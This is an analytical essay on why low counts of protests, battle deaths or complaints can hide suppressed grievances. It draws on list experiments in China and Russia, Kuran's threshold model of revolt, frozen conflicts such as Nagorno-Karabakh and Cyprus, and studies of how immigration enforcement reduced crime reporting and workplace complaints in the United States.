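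These replies are good but don't fully settle the matter. The claim that censors leave local unrest alone is in some tension with King, Pan and Roberts's finding that censors mainly target posts about collective action. Both could be true if censors miss or tolerate a large share of such posts. A local government that discouraged all reporting of trouble would also lower the recorded numbers of protests, demands and threats together, and the event count alone cannot rule this out. Liu and colleagues used duplicate reports of fallen trees in New York to estimate what was missing from their data, but that method would not work here because GDELT records one event however many outlets cover it.

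### List experiments

Surveys can miss discontent just as counts of events can, because a person who is afraid to march may also be afraid to tell an interviewer that she opposes the government. Researchers therefore use a method called a list experiment, which lets people reveal their views without stating them directly.

Suppose researchers want to know how many people in a country support its government. They recruit 2,000 people and randomly split them into two groups of 1,000.

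1. People in the control group see four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle" and "I drink tea every day". They report only how many of the statements are true of them, without saying which.
2. People in the treatment group see the same four statements and one more, "I support the government". They also report only a number.
3. The average answer is 2.1 in the control group and 2.7 in the treatment group.
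4. Because the groups are random, they should agree with the harmless statements about equally often. The extra 0.6 must come from the added statement, so about 60% of people support the government.

A list experiment can estimate how many people hide their lack of support for a government. Researchers give one randomly chosen group a list of harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle" and "I drink tea", and give another group the same list plus "I support the government". People say only how many statements they agree with, so the interviewer isn't told any one person's opinion. In the second group, someone who answers "three" might be a supporter who owns a bicycle and drinks tea, or an opponent who agrees with three of the harmless statements. The difference between the two groups' average answers estimates the share of people who support the government. If that estimate is 60%, but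 90% say they support the government when an interviewer asks them directly, the gap of 30 percentage points is an estimate of preference falsification, which means stating in public a view one does not hold in private, because of social or political pressure.

This privacy makes the estimate less precise. If individual answers vary by about one statement on average, the estimate of 60% has a margin of error of roughly nine points either way, even with 2,000 people, compared with about one point for a direct question put to the same number. The privacy is also incomplete. If someone opposes the government and agrees with none of the harmless statements, her truthful answer is "zero", which reveals her opposition. If she says "one" to be safe, the researchers overestimate support.

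Survey results from China suggest that people conceal a good deal of discontent. In *Self-censorship of Regime Support in Authoritarian States*, Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg (2019) used four list experiments in an online survey and found that support for the regime was about 25 percentage points lower than under direct questioning. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) found that more than 90% of respondents expressed support for the Chinese Communist Party when asked directly, but support was between 50% and 70% in the list experiments. They regard even this as an upper limit, because some people may not trust the method. They also estimate that fear of repression keeps about 40% of Chinese citizens from taking part in protests against the regime.

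In Russia, by contrast, list experiments suggested that Vladimir Putin's popularity was largely genuine. Timothy Frye and colleagues ran them in early 2015, about a year after Russia annexed Crimea, and reported the results in *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017). They estimated his support at around 80%, within ten points of what people said when asked directly. List experiments therefore don't always find hidden opposition, which makes them more credible when they do.

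The same researchers later became more doubtful about the method. In *Is Putin's Popularity (Still) Real?* (2023), they repeated the exercise between late 2020 and mid-2022, and the lists now put support 10 to 20 points below the opinion polls. This gap may come from the method rather than from Russians hiding their opposition. The researchers also ran placebo experiments, in which the added item was one that people had little reason to lie about, and these estimates came out too low as well. People seem to undercount when a list gets longer. In the hypothetical country, if one person in ten forgot to count a statement because the list had five items instead of four, estimated support would fall from 60% to 50% even if nobody concealed an opinion.

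This problem could also account for part of the gap in China. It would have to be severe to explain all 25 points, and fear of the survey itself would have the opposite effect, making support look too high. Many Chinese citizens probably do conceal opposition, but nobody knows how many to within about ten points. The same figures imply that a large share of people, quite possibly a majority, privately support the government.

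### How a quiet country can revolt

Hidden opposition can emerge very suddenly, even though it may seem harmless to a government until then. The economist Timur Kuran explained why in *Now Out of Never* (1991), a study of the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe. These revolutions surprised even the people who took part. A few months after the Berlin Wall fell, a polling institute asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. Only 5% said yes, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise.

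In Kuran's model, each person who dislikes the government weighs the discomfort of pretending to support it against the danger of opposing it openly. The danger shrinks as more people protest, because the police can't arrest everyone. Each person therefore has a threshold, the share of the population that must already be protesting before they will join.

In a hypothetical society of ten people, each person has a threshold, the share of the population that must be protesting before they will join. The thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. The person with a threshold of zero protests, which makes 10% of the population, but the next two people need 20%, so they and everyone else stay at home. An observer sees one protester and nine apparently satisfied citizens.

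Now suppose one of the two people with a threshold of 20% has a bad experience with an official and her threshold drops to 10%. She joins the first protester, which brings the total to 20%. The other person with a threshold of 20% then joins, which raises the total to 30%, so the next person joins, and so on. The process stops at nine protesters, because the last person would join only if everyone were already protesting.

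The average threshold has fallen from 47% to 46%, and the number of protesters has risen from one to nine. No opinion poll could detect such a small change in the public mood. The outcome also depends on details that nobody can observe, as the table shows.

| Society | Thresholds (%) | Protesters |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 1 |
| One threshold falls from 20 to 10 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 9 |
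| The same fall, but the third person has a threshold of 30 | 0, 10, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 2 |
| Nine people who would never join | 0, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 1 |

Nearly everyone in the last row's society might be happy with the government, yet it has as many protesters as the first row's society, which is close to a revolution. A count of protesters therefore can't distinguish the two. Knowing people's thresholds wouldn't show whether they are happy with the government either, because someone with a threshold of 100% might be a loyal supporter or might be terrified.

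The model also helps to explain why arresting a few radicals can be effective. In the second society, if the police jail the person whose threshold is zero before she can protest, nobody starts, and the other eight potential protesters stay at home, as discontented as before. This is an extreme case, because a real country has more than one person willing to go first, but it fits Xu's claim that governments with better information prefer to concentrate on radicals.

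The evidence on whether people behave like this is mixed. In the Zimbabwean panel, opposition supporters and unaffiliated people who saw or heard of dissent in their own community became more willing to protest, by 0.58 points on the four-point scale, and the effect was still present in the next round of calls. They also came to expect more dissent from others, as the model predicts. But *Protests as Strategic Games*, by Davide Cantoni and colleagues (2019), found that students in Hong Kong became less likely to attend a protest march after being told that more of their fellow students planned to go than they had expected. Perhaps they thought they weren't needed.

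The model is also better for explaining past revolutions than for predicting new ones. Researchers can observe thresholds only indirectly, and almost any uprising fits some set of thresholds. Kuran accepted this and concluded that revolutions would continue to surprise people. A lack of protest is weak evidence of contentment in countries where protest is dangerous.

### Tunisia, Egypt and Syria before the revolts

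The Arab revolts of 2010–11 were an early test of Kuran's prediction. In December 2010 a Tunisian street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire after officials confiscated his goods. Protests spread, and within a month President Ben Ali fled the country after 23 years in power. Hosni Mubarak, who had ruled Egypt for almost 30 years, resigned in February 2011. Protests spread through Syria in March, and the government's violent response led to a civil war.

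The Failed States Index, which the Fund for Peace in Washington compiled from twelve social, economic and political indicators, gave little warning of the revolution in Tunisia. Its 2010 edition ranked 177 countries from most to least fragile and placed Tunisia 118th, well inside the less fragile half. It placed Egypt and Syria around 50th, which was a sign of trouble, but dozens of countries with worse ratings had no revolution the following year. Politicians gave no better warning. On 25 January 2011, the day mass protests began in Egypt, the American secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, described the Egyptian government as "stable". A few days later Bashar al-Assad told the *Wall Street Journal* that Syria was stable too, and said this was because his government was close to the beliefs of the people.

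The index is broader than a friction metric, since it includes factors such as economic decline and human rights. Both countries had also seen friction beforehand. Egypt had years of strikes, and a revolt in Tunisia's phosphate-mining region lasted for months in 2008. An analyst who followed these events closely would have had some reason to worry about both countries, but nobody could tell from them how many people outside the factories and mines felt the same way.

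Surveys of well-being came closer to detecting discontent. The polling company Gallup asks people to rate their present and expected future lives from 0 to 10, and describes those who rate both highly as "thriving". In Egypt the share who were thriving fell from 29% in 2005 to about 11% in 2010. In Tunisia it fell from 24% in 2008 to 14% in 2010. Income per person grew in both countries over the same years, so an analyst who relied on economic growth and political calm would have thought life was improving.

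People may have answered this question about their lives honestly because it doesn't mention the government. Someone who would never tell an interviewer that the president should resign might be willing to say that her life has got worse. That makes such questions useful where political ones are unsafe. But the answers don't reliably predict when a revolt will happen, and they don't show what people blame for their unhappiness. Many people became less satisfied with their lives after the 2008 financial crisis, but few of them went on to overthrow a government. It is also easy to pick out a figure as a warning sign after a revolt has happened.

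### Calm with real support behind it

Not every quiet dictatorship is close to revolt. Xu, who documents the harm that surveillance does, also accepts a more favourable explanation of why protest is rare in most stable dictatorships, which is that these governments satisfy people by providing social order and broad, long-term economic growth, which almost everyone values. If a government builds roads and clinics that people had been demanding, and they stop protesting, part of the fall in protest comes from redress.

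Frye and colleagues found that most Russians who expressed support for Putin in 2015 meant it, and list experiments in China suggest that roughly half the population or more privately supports the Communist Party. Some of that support may depend on censorship, since people who never hear about an abuse can't hold it against the government. But such support isn't preference falsification, and it would be wrong to count all of these people as frightened opponents.

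Governments often expand services and repression at the same time. When the Arab revolts spread in early 2011, the Saudi government announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, wages and jobs, and it also banned demonstrations. Saudi Arabia stayed mostly calm. Some Saudis probably had less to complain about, and some were probably too afraid to protest, but the number of protests doesn't show how many were in each group. The spending also addressed only some grievances. It may have provided a house for a family that needed one, but it didn't resolve a family's grievance about a relative held as a political prisoner.

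Xu's findings suggest that this arrangement could weaken as surveillance improves. In his theory, a government spends money to keep everyone satisfied, including people who would never protest, partly because it doesn't know whom to arrest. Once the police can identify the radicals, the government has less need to buy everyone else's support, and protests can stay rare while public services get worse.

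## Is a frozen conflict a solved one?

A count of battle deaths doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to complain, but fighting can stop while the dispute behind it continues. A frozen conflict is a dispute in which fighting has largely stopped without a settlement. A friction metric that relies on deaths will score it as a success.

### The 25-death threshold

Researchers often use the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden to identify which conflicts are under way. UCDP defines an armed conflict as a contested "incompatibility" over government or territory in which fighting between two parties, at least one of them a government, causes at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. The incompatibility is the clash between the parties' stated positions, such as a region's demand for independence and a government's refusal. UCDP classifies a conflict as a war when it reaches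 1,000 battle-related deaths in a year. The coders count civilians as well as soldiers, but only deaths they can verify in some way.

When deaths fall below 25, UCDP codes the fighting as ended, whether or not the dispute has been settled. If there was no peace agreement, ceasefire or victory, the coders usually record the reason as "low activity" or "no activity". Suppose two armies face each other across a line of trenches, and snipers kill 30 soldiers one year and 20 the next. UCDP would code the conflict as active in the first year and inactive in the second, although both armies are still in their trenches and neither government has given up its claim.

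UCDP doesn't treat a frozen conflict as settled. It defines a ceasefire agreement as one that regulates the fighting without addressing the incompatibility. If fighting over the same incompatibility resumes, UCDP treats it as the same conflict, however many years have passed. A list of active conflicts can therefore leave out conflicts that are still unresolved.

### How often do frozen conflicts return to war?

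Klosek, Bahenský and colleagues (2021), in *Frozen conflicts in world politics*, identify frozen conflicts by the unresolved dispute rather than the number of deaths. They look for wars that ended without a stable peace, where the core issues remain open and renewed violence is a real threat. They found 42 cases between 1946 and 2011, each following a war with at least 500 battle deaths. In 17 of them, one side was a de facto state, which governs territory without general recognition. The table counts the outcomes in their *Frozen Conflict Dataset*.

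| Outcome by 2011 | Conflicts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Still frozen | 23 | North and South Korea, Cyprus and Turkey |
| Ended peacefully | 11 | Egypt and Israel, China and Vietnam |
| Ended in war | 4 | Russia and Chechnya, Sri Lanka and the Tamil Tigers |
| Withered away | 4 | Iraq and Kuwait, Indonesia and Aceh |

War ended only four of the 42, and two of those were the American and British conflicts with Iraq, which both ended with the 2003 invasion. These figures understate how often frozen conflicts become violent, because a war is counted only if it ended the freeze. Egypt and Israel appear as one frozen conflict that lasted from 1949 to 1979 and ended peacefully, although they fought wars in 1956, 1967 and 1973. India and Pakistan have been on the list since 1949 and have also fought several wars.

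### Nagorno-Karabakh from 1994 to 2020

Nagorno-Karabakh is a mountainous region of Azerbaijan, and until recently most of its people were Armenian. UCDP's *Azerbaijan* describes a dispute that Soviet rule suppressed for decades. In 1988 the regional council voted to join Armenia. When the Soviet Union collapsed, the dispute became a war between Azerbaijan and a self-declared republic that Armenia supported. A ceasefire in May 1994 left Armenian forces in control of the region and a good deal of land around it.

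By then the conflict had driven more than a million people from their homes, according to International Crisis Group. Azerbaijanis fled Armenia, Nagorno-Karabakh and the surrounding districts, and Armenians fled the rest of Azerbaijan. In 1992 the Armenian forces of Nagorno-Karabakh killed Azerbaijani civilians, including fleeing refugees. Some researchers think the aim was to clear the region of Azerbaijanis, according to UCDP's *Republic of Artsakh*.

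The table adds up UCDP's best estimates of deaths and sets them beside what the parties had still not settled.

| Years | Deaths | What remained unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–94 | 4,845 | The region's status, control of the surrounding districts and the return of displaced people |
| 1995–2001 | 123 | The same, after three peace plans failed |
| 2002–03 | 0 | The same, with talks stalled |
| 2004–13 | 167 | The same, while both sides rearmed |
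| 2014–17 | 295 | The same, after Azerbaijan captured some positions in April 2016 |
| 2018–19 | 28 | The same, with no visible progress in talks |
| 2020 | 7,538 | The status of the area that Armenians still held |
| 2021–23 | 810 | The same, until the Armenians fled in September 2023 |
| 2024–25 | 0 | The peace treaty and the claims of the Armenians who fled |

From 1995 to 2019 deaths rose and fell, but the dispute barely changed. In 1996 mediators proposed autonomy for Nagorno-Karabakh within Azerbaijan, and Armenia vetoed it. A 1997 plan dealt with everything except the region's status. Both presidents accepted it, but Nagorno-Karabakh's leaders refused, and anger in Armenia helped bring down the country's president. Azerbaijan rejected the next plan, a "common state" of two equal partners. The Madrid principles of 2007 combined an Armenian withdrawal from the surrounding districts,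 the return of Azerbaijani refugees and a later referendum on status. Talks on them had deadlocked by 2011.

Under a mechanical reading of the 25-death rule, this conflict ended six times between 1994 and 2017 and started again each time. In 2005 and 2012 the estimate was exactly 25, so one death fewer would have taken the conflict off the list. The Conflict Recurrence Database of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) includes every violent event related to a conflict and counts a recurrence only after a gap of at least a calendar year. Under that rule, the same annual totals would show only one break before 2020, in 2002 and 2003.

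The totals are probably too low. Sanamyan (2015) lists 72 conflict deaths in 2014, including some from mines, whereas UCDP's best estimate is 46. The definitions differ, but a gap this large could easily determine whether a quiet year crosses the threshold.

Both sides also used the quiet years to prepare for another war. Smetana and Ludvik (2019), in *Between War and Peace*, point out that the word "frozen" can wrongly suggest that nothing changes. Azerbaijan spent oil income on weapons, the two governments entered an arms race, and in some places the opposing trenches moved to within 20 to 40 metres of each other. Deaths rose between 2013 and 2016, which gave some warning, but then fell for three years in a row. In January 2020 CivilNet (2020) reported that 2019 had been the first year in over a decade without a civilian death from the conflict, although the political talks had made no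 evident progress. UCDP put total deaths from the conflict in 2019 at 11.

On 27 September 2020 Azerbaijan attacked along the whole front line. The war lasted six weeks and accounted for most of the year's 7,538 deaths, about twelve times the total for the previous 25 years.

### What the count records after people have gone

Russia brokered a ceasefire in November 2020 and sent about 2,000 peacekeepers. Armenian forces gave up the surrounding districts, while the self-declared republic, by then called Artsakh, kept part of Nagorno-Karabakh. WPXI's *Armenian prime minister proposes new constitution in bid for peace with Azerbaijan* recounts what followed. In late 2022 Azerbaijan began blocking the only road to Armenia, and the peacekeepers did not intervene. Food and medicine ran short for months. In September 2023 Azerbaijan launched an offensive, and the Armenian authorities surrendered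 after a day. Most of the region's 120,000 Armenians fled, despite Azerbaijan's promise to respect their rights.

The conflict killed about sixteen times as many people in 2020 as in 2023, when UCDP recorded 462 deaths. But in 2023 the Armenians of Nagorno-Karabakh lost their homes and their government. UCDP counts only deaths from armed force, so its figures also leave out the harm of the blockade, such as people going without medicine.

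The count for 2024 was zero, and UCDP recorded no organised violence in Azerbaijan in 2025 either. UCDP describes the conflict as terminated, which is reasonable because its definitions require two parties and the Republic of Artsakh dissolved on 1 January 2024. But the count would be the same whether or not the exiles had been compensated, and whether they were content in Armenia or wanted to return. Their departure lowered the count just as demolishing a district lowered complaints in the imaginary city, though in this case a whole population left.

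The low death counts between 1995 and 2019 also failed to reflect the earlier expulsions of Azerbaijanis, who still couldn't go home. The 2020 war made that year the deadliest in the series, but it also put the surrounding districts back under Azerbaijan's control, which removed an obstacle to the refugees' return. Landmines still killed more than a dozen civilians in 2021, mostly in areas that Armenian forces had held. An Azerbaijani refugee could reasonably regard 2020 as the start of redress, although judged by deaths alone it was a catastrophe.

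The two governments have come closer to a settlement since then. They agreed on the text of a peace treaty in March 2025, and their foreign ministers initialled it in Washington on 8 August, but the leaders signed only a declaration that they would work towards signing it. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Armenia PM hopes for Azerbaijan peace treaty within 5 years*, the draft commits both countries to respect each other's territory, renounce territorial claims and establish diplomatic relations. OC Media's *What happened between Armenia and Azerbaijan last week?* cites a Western official as saying that it also requires them to drop international lawsuits. If so, the treaty would end one of the few ways to press a grievance about the war or the expulsions.

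Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, has said he will sign the peace treaty once Armenia changes its constitution (Azatutyun, *Aliyev Sticks To Key Precondition For Peace Deal With Armenia*, 2025). The constitution refers indirectly to unification with Nagorno-Karabakh. Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, presented a draft constitution without the reference on 23 November 2026, when the treaty was still unsigned. His party is six seats short of the two-thirds majority it needs to call a referendum, and the opposition refuses to help.

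Some of this is real improvement. Goods now reach Armenia across Azerbaijani territory, and Daily Sabah's *Armenia takes major step for peace with Azerbaijan* puts the total at 105,000 tonnes in the year from November 2025. The change to the constitution also has respectable precedents. Eurasia Review's *Azerbaijan-Armenia Normalization*, which is sympathetic to Azerbaijan, compares it with the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, under which Ireland replaced its claim to Northern Ireland with the principle of consent. But the people whose consent mattered there still lived in Northern Ireland. A treaty can settle the border between Armenia and Azerbaijan, and could prevent another war, without resolving anything for the Armenians who used to live in Nagorno-Karabakh.

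### Calm in Cyprus

Cyprus has been calm for much longer. In 1974 a coup by supporters of union with Greece prompted a Turkish invasion, which divided the island. Most Greek Cypriots in the north fled south, and most Turkish Cypriots in the south later moved north. Very few people have died in the conflict since. Yet Davis's survey of 2020, *Armed conflict and peace processes in Europe*, still placed Cyprus among conflicts that were largely inactive but unresolved.

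Only Turkey recognises the state that Turkish Cypriots declared in the north in 1983. In 2004 both sides voted on a United Nations plan to reunite Cyprus. About two-thirds of Turkish Cypriot voters accepted it, and about three-quarters of Greek Cypriot voters rejected it. Many families still claim houses and land on the other side of the dividing line. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the rights of Titina Loizidou, a Greek Cypriot who could not reach her property in the north. Well over a thousand similar cases followed.

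The choice of indicator matters a great deal in Cyprus, where deaths have been close to zero for decades but lawsuits would show a persistent grievance. Greek Cypriots could keep pressing their claims because they had a recognised government, a free press and access to an international court. The Armenians who left Nagorno-Karabakh have fewer ways to be heard, particularly if Armenia gives up its legal cases. Yet both conflicts look equally peaceful in the death figures, which can be low whether a dispute is loud or silent.

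### Peace without negotiation

Some governments pursue this kind of quiet as policy. Lewis, Heathershaw and Megoran (2018), in *Illiberal peace*, call this authoritarian conflict management. Such governments avoid genuine negotiation, reject outside mediation, ignore the causes of the conflict, and rely on coercion and a hierarchy of loyal allies. Their officials typically deny that grievances cause rebellion, blame greed or a weak state instead, and try to remove the opportunity to rebel. In the complaint model, they try to reduce people's ability to act on a wrong, while the number of wrongs stays the same or rises.

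Lewis and colleagues draw on cases from Russia, Sri Lanka, China, Ethiopia, Rwanda and Turkey, and describe control over three areas of life.

Governments first try to control what people say and know about the conflict. Ethiopia routinely refused to let journalists enter the Ogaden region during its campaign against rebels there. Sri Lanka's president declared in 2007 that the country had no ethnic conflict, only a fight against terrorists, and peace organisations became reluctant to use the word "peace". Keeping reporters out directly affects death counts, because UCDP's coders have to verify deaths, which is harder where reporters cannot go. UCDP's separate count of deliberate killings of civilians also excludes extrajudicial killings in government facilities, so if a state kills its opponents in prison, their deaths may be missing from both counts.

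Control of space includes architecture as well as military patrols, house-to-house searches and forced resettlement. Russia rebuilt the ruined Chechen capital, Grozny, under a programme called "No Traces of War". In Kashgar, the Chinese authorities demolished traditional Uighur neighbourhoods and built modern apartment blocks, which gave officials easier access to what had been private or communal areas.

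Economic control means cutting off money to rebels and directing it to loyal groups. Russia has spent at least $14 billion on rebuilding Chechnya since 2001, and some of it has gone through local elite networks. Corruption of this kind can help keep the peace, since powerful people have less reason to fight if they would lose their income by doing so.

The Karabakh case fits this model only partly. The two governments negotiated for decades, and Russia mediated in 2020. But a blockade and an offensive ultimately decided the region's fate, and its Armenian residents left without an agreed settlement with Azerbaijan.

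Lewis and colleagues doubt that such methods can contain a conflict in the long run if people's grievances remain. This is an expectation rather than a finding, and they leave the question of how well the methods work to later research. Chechnya, however, has had no large-scale war for many years, which suggests that an unjust peace can last. If so, even a long calm is poor evidence that anyone has solved the problem.

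### The case for a ceasefire without justice

The Karabakh figures show how many lives negative peace can save. The war killed an average of 1,615 people a year between 1992 and 1994, by UCDP's estimates. One more year at that rate would have killed over two and a half times as many people as the next 25 years did. Even if the 2020 war is blamed on the ceasefire, the deaths from 1995 to 2020 equal about five more years of fighting at the old rate. Nobody knows how long the first war would have lasted without the ceasefire, but a generation of young men on both sides grew up with a much smaller risk of dying in combat.

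Demands for justice can also make a war longer. By the spring of 1952, negotiators in Korea had settled most of the terms of an armistice but still disagreed about prisoners of war. The American government refused to force prisoners to return to China or North Korea against their will. It had a strong moral case, since some prisoners had good reason to fear punishment. Fighting continued for more than a year, and tens of thousands of people died before the two sides agreed on an armistice in July 1953. The dispute about prisoners wasn't the only obstacle, but it caused much of the delay.

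The Korean armistice never became a peace treaty, and the conflict is one of the 23 still frozen in 2011. South Korea has since become rich and democratic. Ludvik and Bahenský, in *Russia Ukraine Frozen Conflict*, cite it and Israel as countries that developed successfully despite a frozen conflict, and they argue that a continued freeze between Russia and Ukraine is "not the worst possible outcome". On their reading of the historical cases, war ended a frozen conflict only when one side captured the other's capital and imposed a new regime. If a decisive end requires that, many people would prefer to live with an unsettled border.

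In many wars the parties also disagree about what justice is. Armenians in Nagorno-Karabakh demanded the right to govern themselves, while Azerbaijanis demanded their territory and the right to go home. A mediator who refused to stop the shooting until both had justice might have waited forever. Sometimes only an authoritarian state is willing to mediate, and Ohanyan (2022), in *‘Illiberal peace’*, acknowledges the argument that people in a war can't be too choosy about who helps to end it. Lewis and colleagues accept that citizens may prefer a harsh order, at least for a time, to all-out civil war.

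Negotiation doesn't reliably produce a just society either. Lewis and colleagues cite a study of 130 civil wars by Monica Toft, who found that countries usually became more authoritarian over the 20 years after a government victory, but the long-term results of negotiated settlements were even worse. So someone who rejects an imposed peace as undemocratic can't assume a negotiated one would have turned out better.

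All of this is a good reason to want ceasefires and to count deaths carefully, but ceasefires often fail. *Introducing the ETH/PRIO Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset* (Clayton, Nygård and colleagues, 2022) lists 2,202 ceasefires in 109 civil conflicts between 1989 and 2020, or about 20 per conflict. Many were unilateral or informal, and some had limited aims, but most did not end the fighting permanently.

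The argument for ceasefires also depends on admitting what they leave unresolved. A mediator can reasonably ask refugees to accept a truce now and wait for their claims to be heard only if somebody keeps treating those claims as open. In January 2020, the figure of 11 deaths was good evidence that fewer people were dying in Nagorno-Karabakh, and a good reason to protect the ceasefire. But it was no evidence that Armenians and Azerbaijanis had agreed on who would govern the region or who could live there, and it did not show that deaths would stay low for another year.

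## What does a fall in complaints show?

Complaint counts can mislead even in a democracy with independent courts and a free press. In the United States, the Secure Communities immigration programme made some crime victims more reluctant to call the police. Researchers measured both the number of crimes and the share that victims reported.

### Secure Communities and unreported crime

The programme began in 2008. Local jails already sent the fingerprints of everyone they booked to the FBI for a criminal background check. Under the programme, the Department of Homeland Security also received the fingerprints, compared them with immigration records and could ask the jail to hold a person for deportation. The programme led to more than 400,000 deportations between 2008 and 2014, according to Econofact's *Can Heightened Immigration Enforcement Increase Crime?* (2025).

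Officials presented Secure Communities as a way to reduce crime, and it applied to people under arrest, not to victims. But many immigrants believed that the local police now worked as immigration agents. In a 2012 survey, 44% of Latinos said they were less likely to contact the police after a crime because they feared questions about their own immigration status or that of people they knew. Even among Latinos born in the United States, 28% said this.

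Gonçalves, Jácome and Weisburst (2024), in *Community Engagement and Public Safety*, studied the programme's effects on victimisation and reporting using the National Crime Victimization Survey, which covers unreported crimes and records each respondent's ethnicity. Counties joined the programme at different times between October 2008 and January 2013, partly because of technical constraints, and the timing had little to do with local crime rates. The researchers compared Hispanic residents of counties that joined earlier with those of the last quarter of counties to join, ending the comparison when those last counties began to take part. Before the programme, victimisation and reporting had followed similar trends in both groups. The table gives their estimates for the two years after a county joined.

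| Outcome for Hispanic residents | Level before | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of suffering a crime in a given month | 0.9% | Up 0.15 percentage points (16%) |
| Share of crimes that victims reported to the police | 33% | Down 9.5 percentage points (about 30%) |
| Chance of suffering a crime and reporting it | not given | No detectable change |

Neither victimisation nor reporting changed among non-Hispanic residents overall. If the estimates hold for the whole country, Hispanic residents suffered about 1.3 million additional crimes in two years. Three earlier groups of researchers had used police records to study Secure Communities and found no meaningful effect on crime. They were right about reported crime, but police records did not show that Hispanic residents were suffering more crimes and reporting a smaller share of them.

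If there were 16% more crimes and each was 30% less likely to be reported to the police, reports would fall by about 19%. The direct estimate of the change in reports was close to zero, and the margins of error might account for the difference. Someone who used reported crime as a friction metric would have seen either no change or an improvement.

Gonçalves and colleagues think that victims' silence itself caused most of the extra crime, and they set out why in a simple model. If v is the chance that a victim reports a crime, a person will commit it when:

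M > c + v × a × (x + p × D)

M is the gain from the crime, and c is what the offender gives up to commit it, such as other opportunities. The chance that the police catch the offender once they know about the crime is a, and x is the ordinary punishment. The chance of referral to immigration officials is p, and D is the loss from being deported. Secure Communities raised p, which should have deterred immigrants from crime. But victims also feared deportation, so v fell. A lower v reduces the whole expected punishment, so crime became safer for offenders who faced no risk of deportation.

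Several findings support this explanation. Groups of counties with larger falls in reporting also had larger rises in victimisation. Non-Hispanic people in heavily Hispanic neighbourhoods also suffered more crime, as one would expect if offenders chose places where victims seldom called the police. Arrest records from 75 cities show that the Hispanic share of those arrested fell, which makes it less likely that victimisation rose because the programme's harm to Hispanic people's job prospects pushed some of them into crime.

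Gonçalves, Jácome and Weisburst (2026) calculate in the newest version of their study that a 10% decline in reporting increases offending by 7.9%. The 2024 draft implied about 5%, so the size of this effect is less certain than its direction. The effect matters for any friction metric because the fall in the voice rate, v, seems to have pushed up the number of wrongs, W, whereas the two could move separately in the imaginary city's complaint model.

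People who are afraid to call the police might also be afraid to talk to a government interviewer. The researchers found no detectable fall in response rates, even in neighbourhoods with many Hispanic residents. They calculated that even if everyone who stopped answering was Hispanic and had suffered no crime, this could explain at most about a quarter of the estimated rise in victimisation. People may have kept answering because interviewers can work in Spanish and stress that answers are confidential.

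But in 2015 the government narrowed its immigration enforcement through the Priority Enforcement Program, which concentrated on people convicted of serious crimes. Jácome (2021), in *The Effect of Immigration Enforcement on Crime Reporting*, found that Hispanic residents then reported 4% more crimes to the Dallas police, which she attributes to a greater willingness to report. The city's crime figures would have looked slightly worse because some residents had become less afraid of the police.

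### Complaints about dangerous work

Workplace regulators rely on complaints to decide where to inspect. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) could inspect fewer than 1% of the eight million workplaces it regulated in 2016. Complaints prompted about a fifth of its inspections between 2006 and 2016.

Grittner and Johnson (2021), in *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide*, found that Secure Communities reduced safety complaints at workplaces with Hispanic workers while injuries there increased. Their earlier draft, *Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations* (2020), estimated the size of these effects by comparing industries with different shares of Hispanic workers, in counties that joined the programme at different times. In an industry where every worker was Hispanic, the programme would have cut complaints by at least 18% and raised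 serious injuries by at least 16%, relative to an industry with no Hispanic workers. Few workforces are at either extreme, so the typical effect was smaller.

OSHA is independent of the immigration authorities, but workers had some reason to doubt it. In July 2005, immigration agents posing as OSHA officials told construction workers at an air force base in Goldsboro, North Carolina, to attend a compulsory safety meeting, then arrested undocumented workers who came. Complaints then dropped sharply at North Carolina workplaces with many Hispanic workers and stayed roughly level at those with few.

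Grittner and Johnson argue that employers noticed their workers had become less likely to complain, so they expected fewer inspections and spent less on safety. Inspectors found more violations at the affected workplaces, which supports this argument. Complaints and injuries did not change in this way where a union represented the workers, which also supports it, because a union can help workers complain anonymously. The injury figures come from inspections that followed a serious accident, so they miss any accident that an employer hid.

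The same fear had returned by early 2025. Paula Flores, a Mexican immigrant pruning grapevines near Bakersfield, California, told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that she had no complaints about her current job. But if supervisors threatened workers with immigration enforcement, she said, "Obviously, nobody would report anything." An OSHA office would receive no complaints from her vineyard whether the workers had nothing to report or were afraid to report.

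### Reprisal at work

Employers can also make threats that don't involve deportation. Federal law forbids American employers to punish workers who report safety hazards, but Grittner and Johnson describe its enforcement as practically non-existent. Better protection appears to reduce injuries. Most American employers can dismiss workers without giving a reason, but many state courts have made an exception that forbids firing them for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, found that injuries fell substantially in states that adopted this exception.

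The main American authority on workplace harassment is the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws against discrimination at work and relies entirely on employees' complaints. In 2016 its task force on workplace harassment reviewed the research and concluded that about three in four people who experience harassment never mention it to a supervisor, manager or union representative. Estimates of the share who file a formal complaint ran from 6% to 13%. The task force also cited a 2003 study in which 75% of employees who spoke out about mistreatment faced some form of retaliation, from cold treatment by colleagues to dismissal. That figure comes from one study, but a worker deciding whether to complain might reasonably take it seriously.

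The task force also found that the reported rate of harassment depends on how researchers ask about it. In representative surveys that left "sexual harassment" undefined, about 25% of women said they had experienced it at work. The figure was about 40% when interviewers described specific behaviour, such as unwanted sexual attention. Some women had evidently experienced the behaviour without calling it harassment, and people are less likely to complain about something they have no name for.

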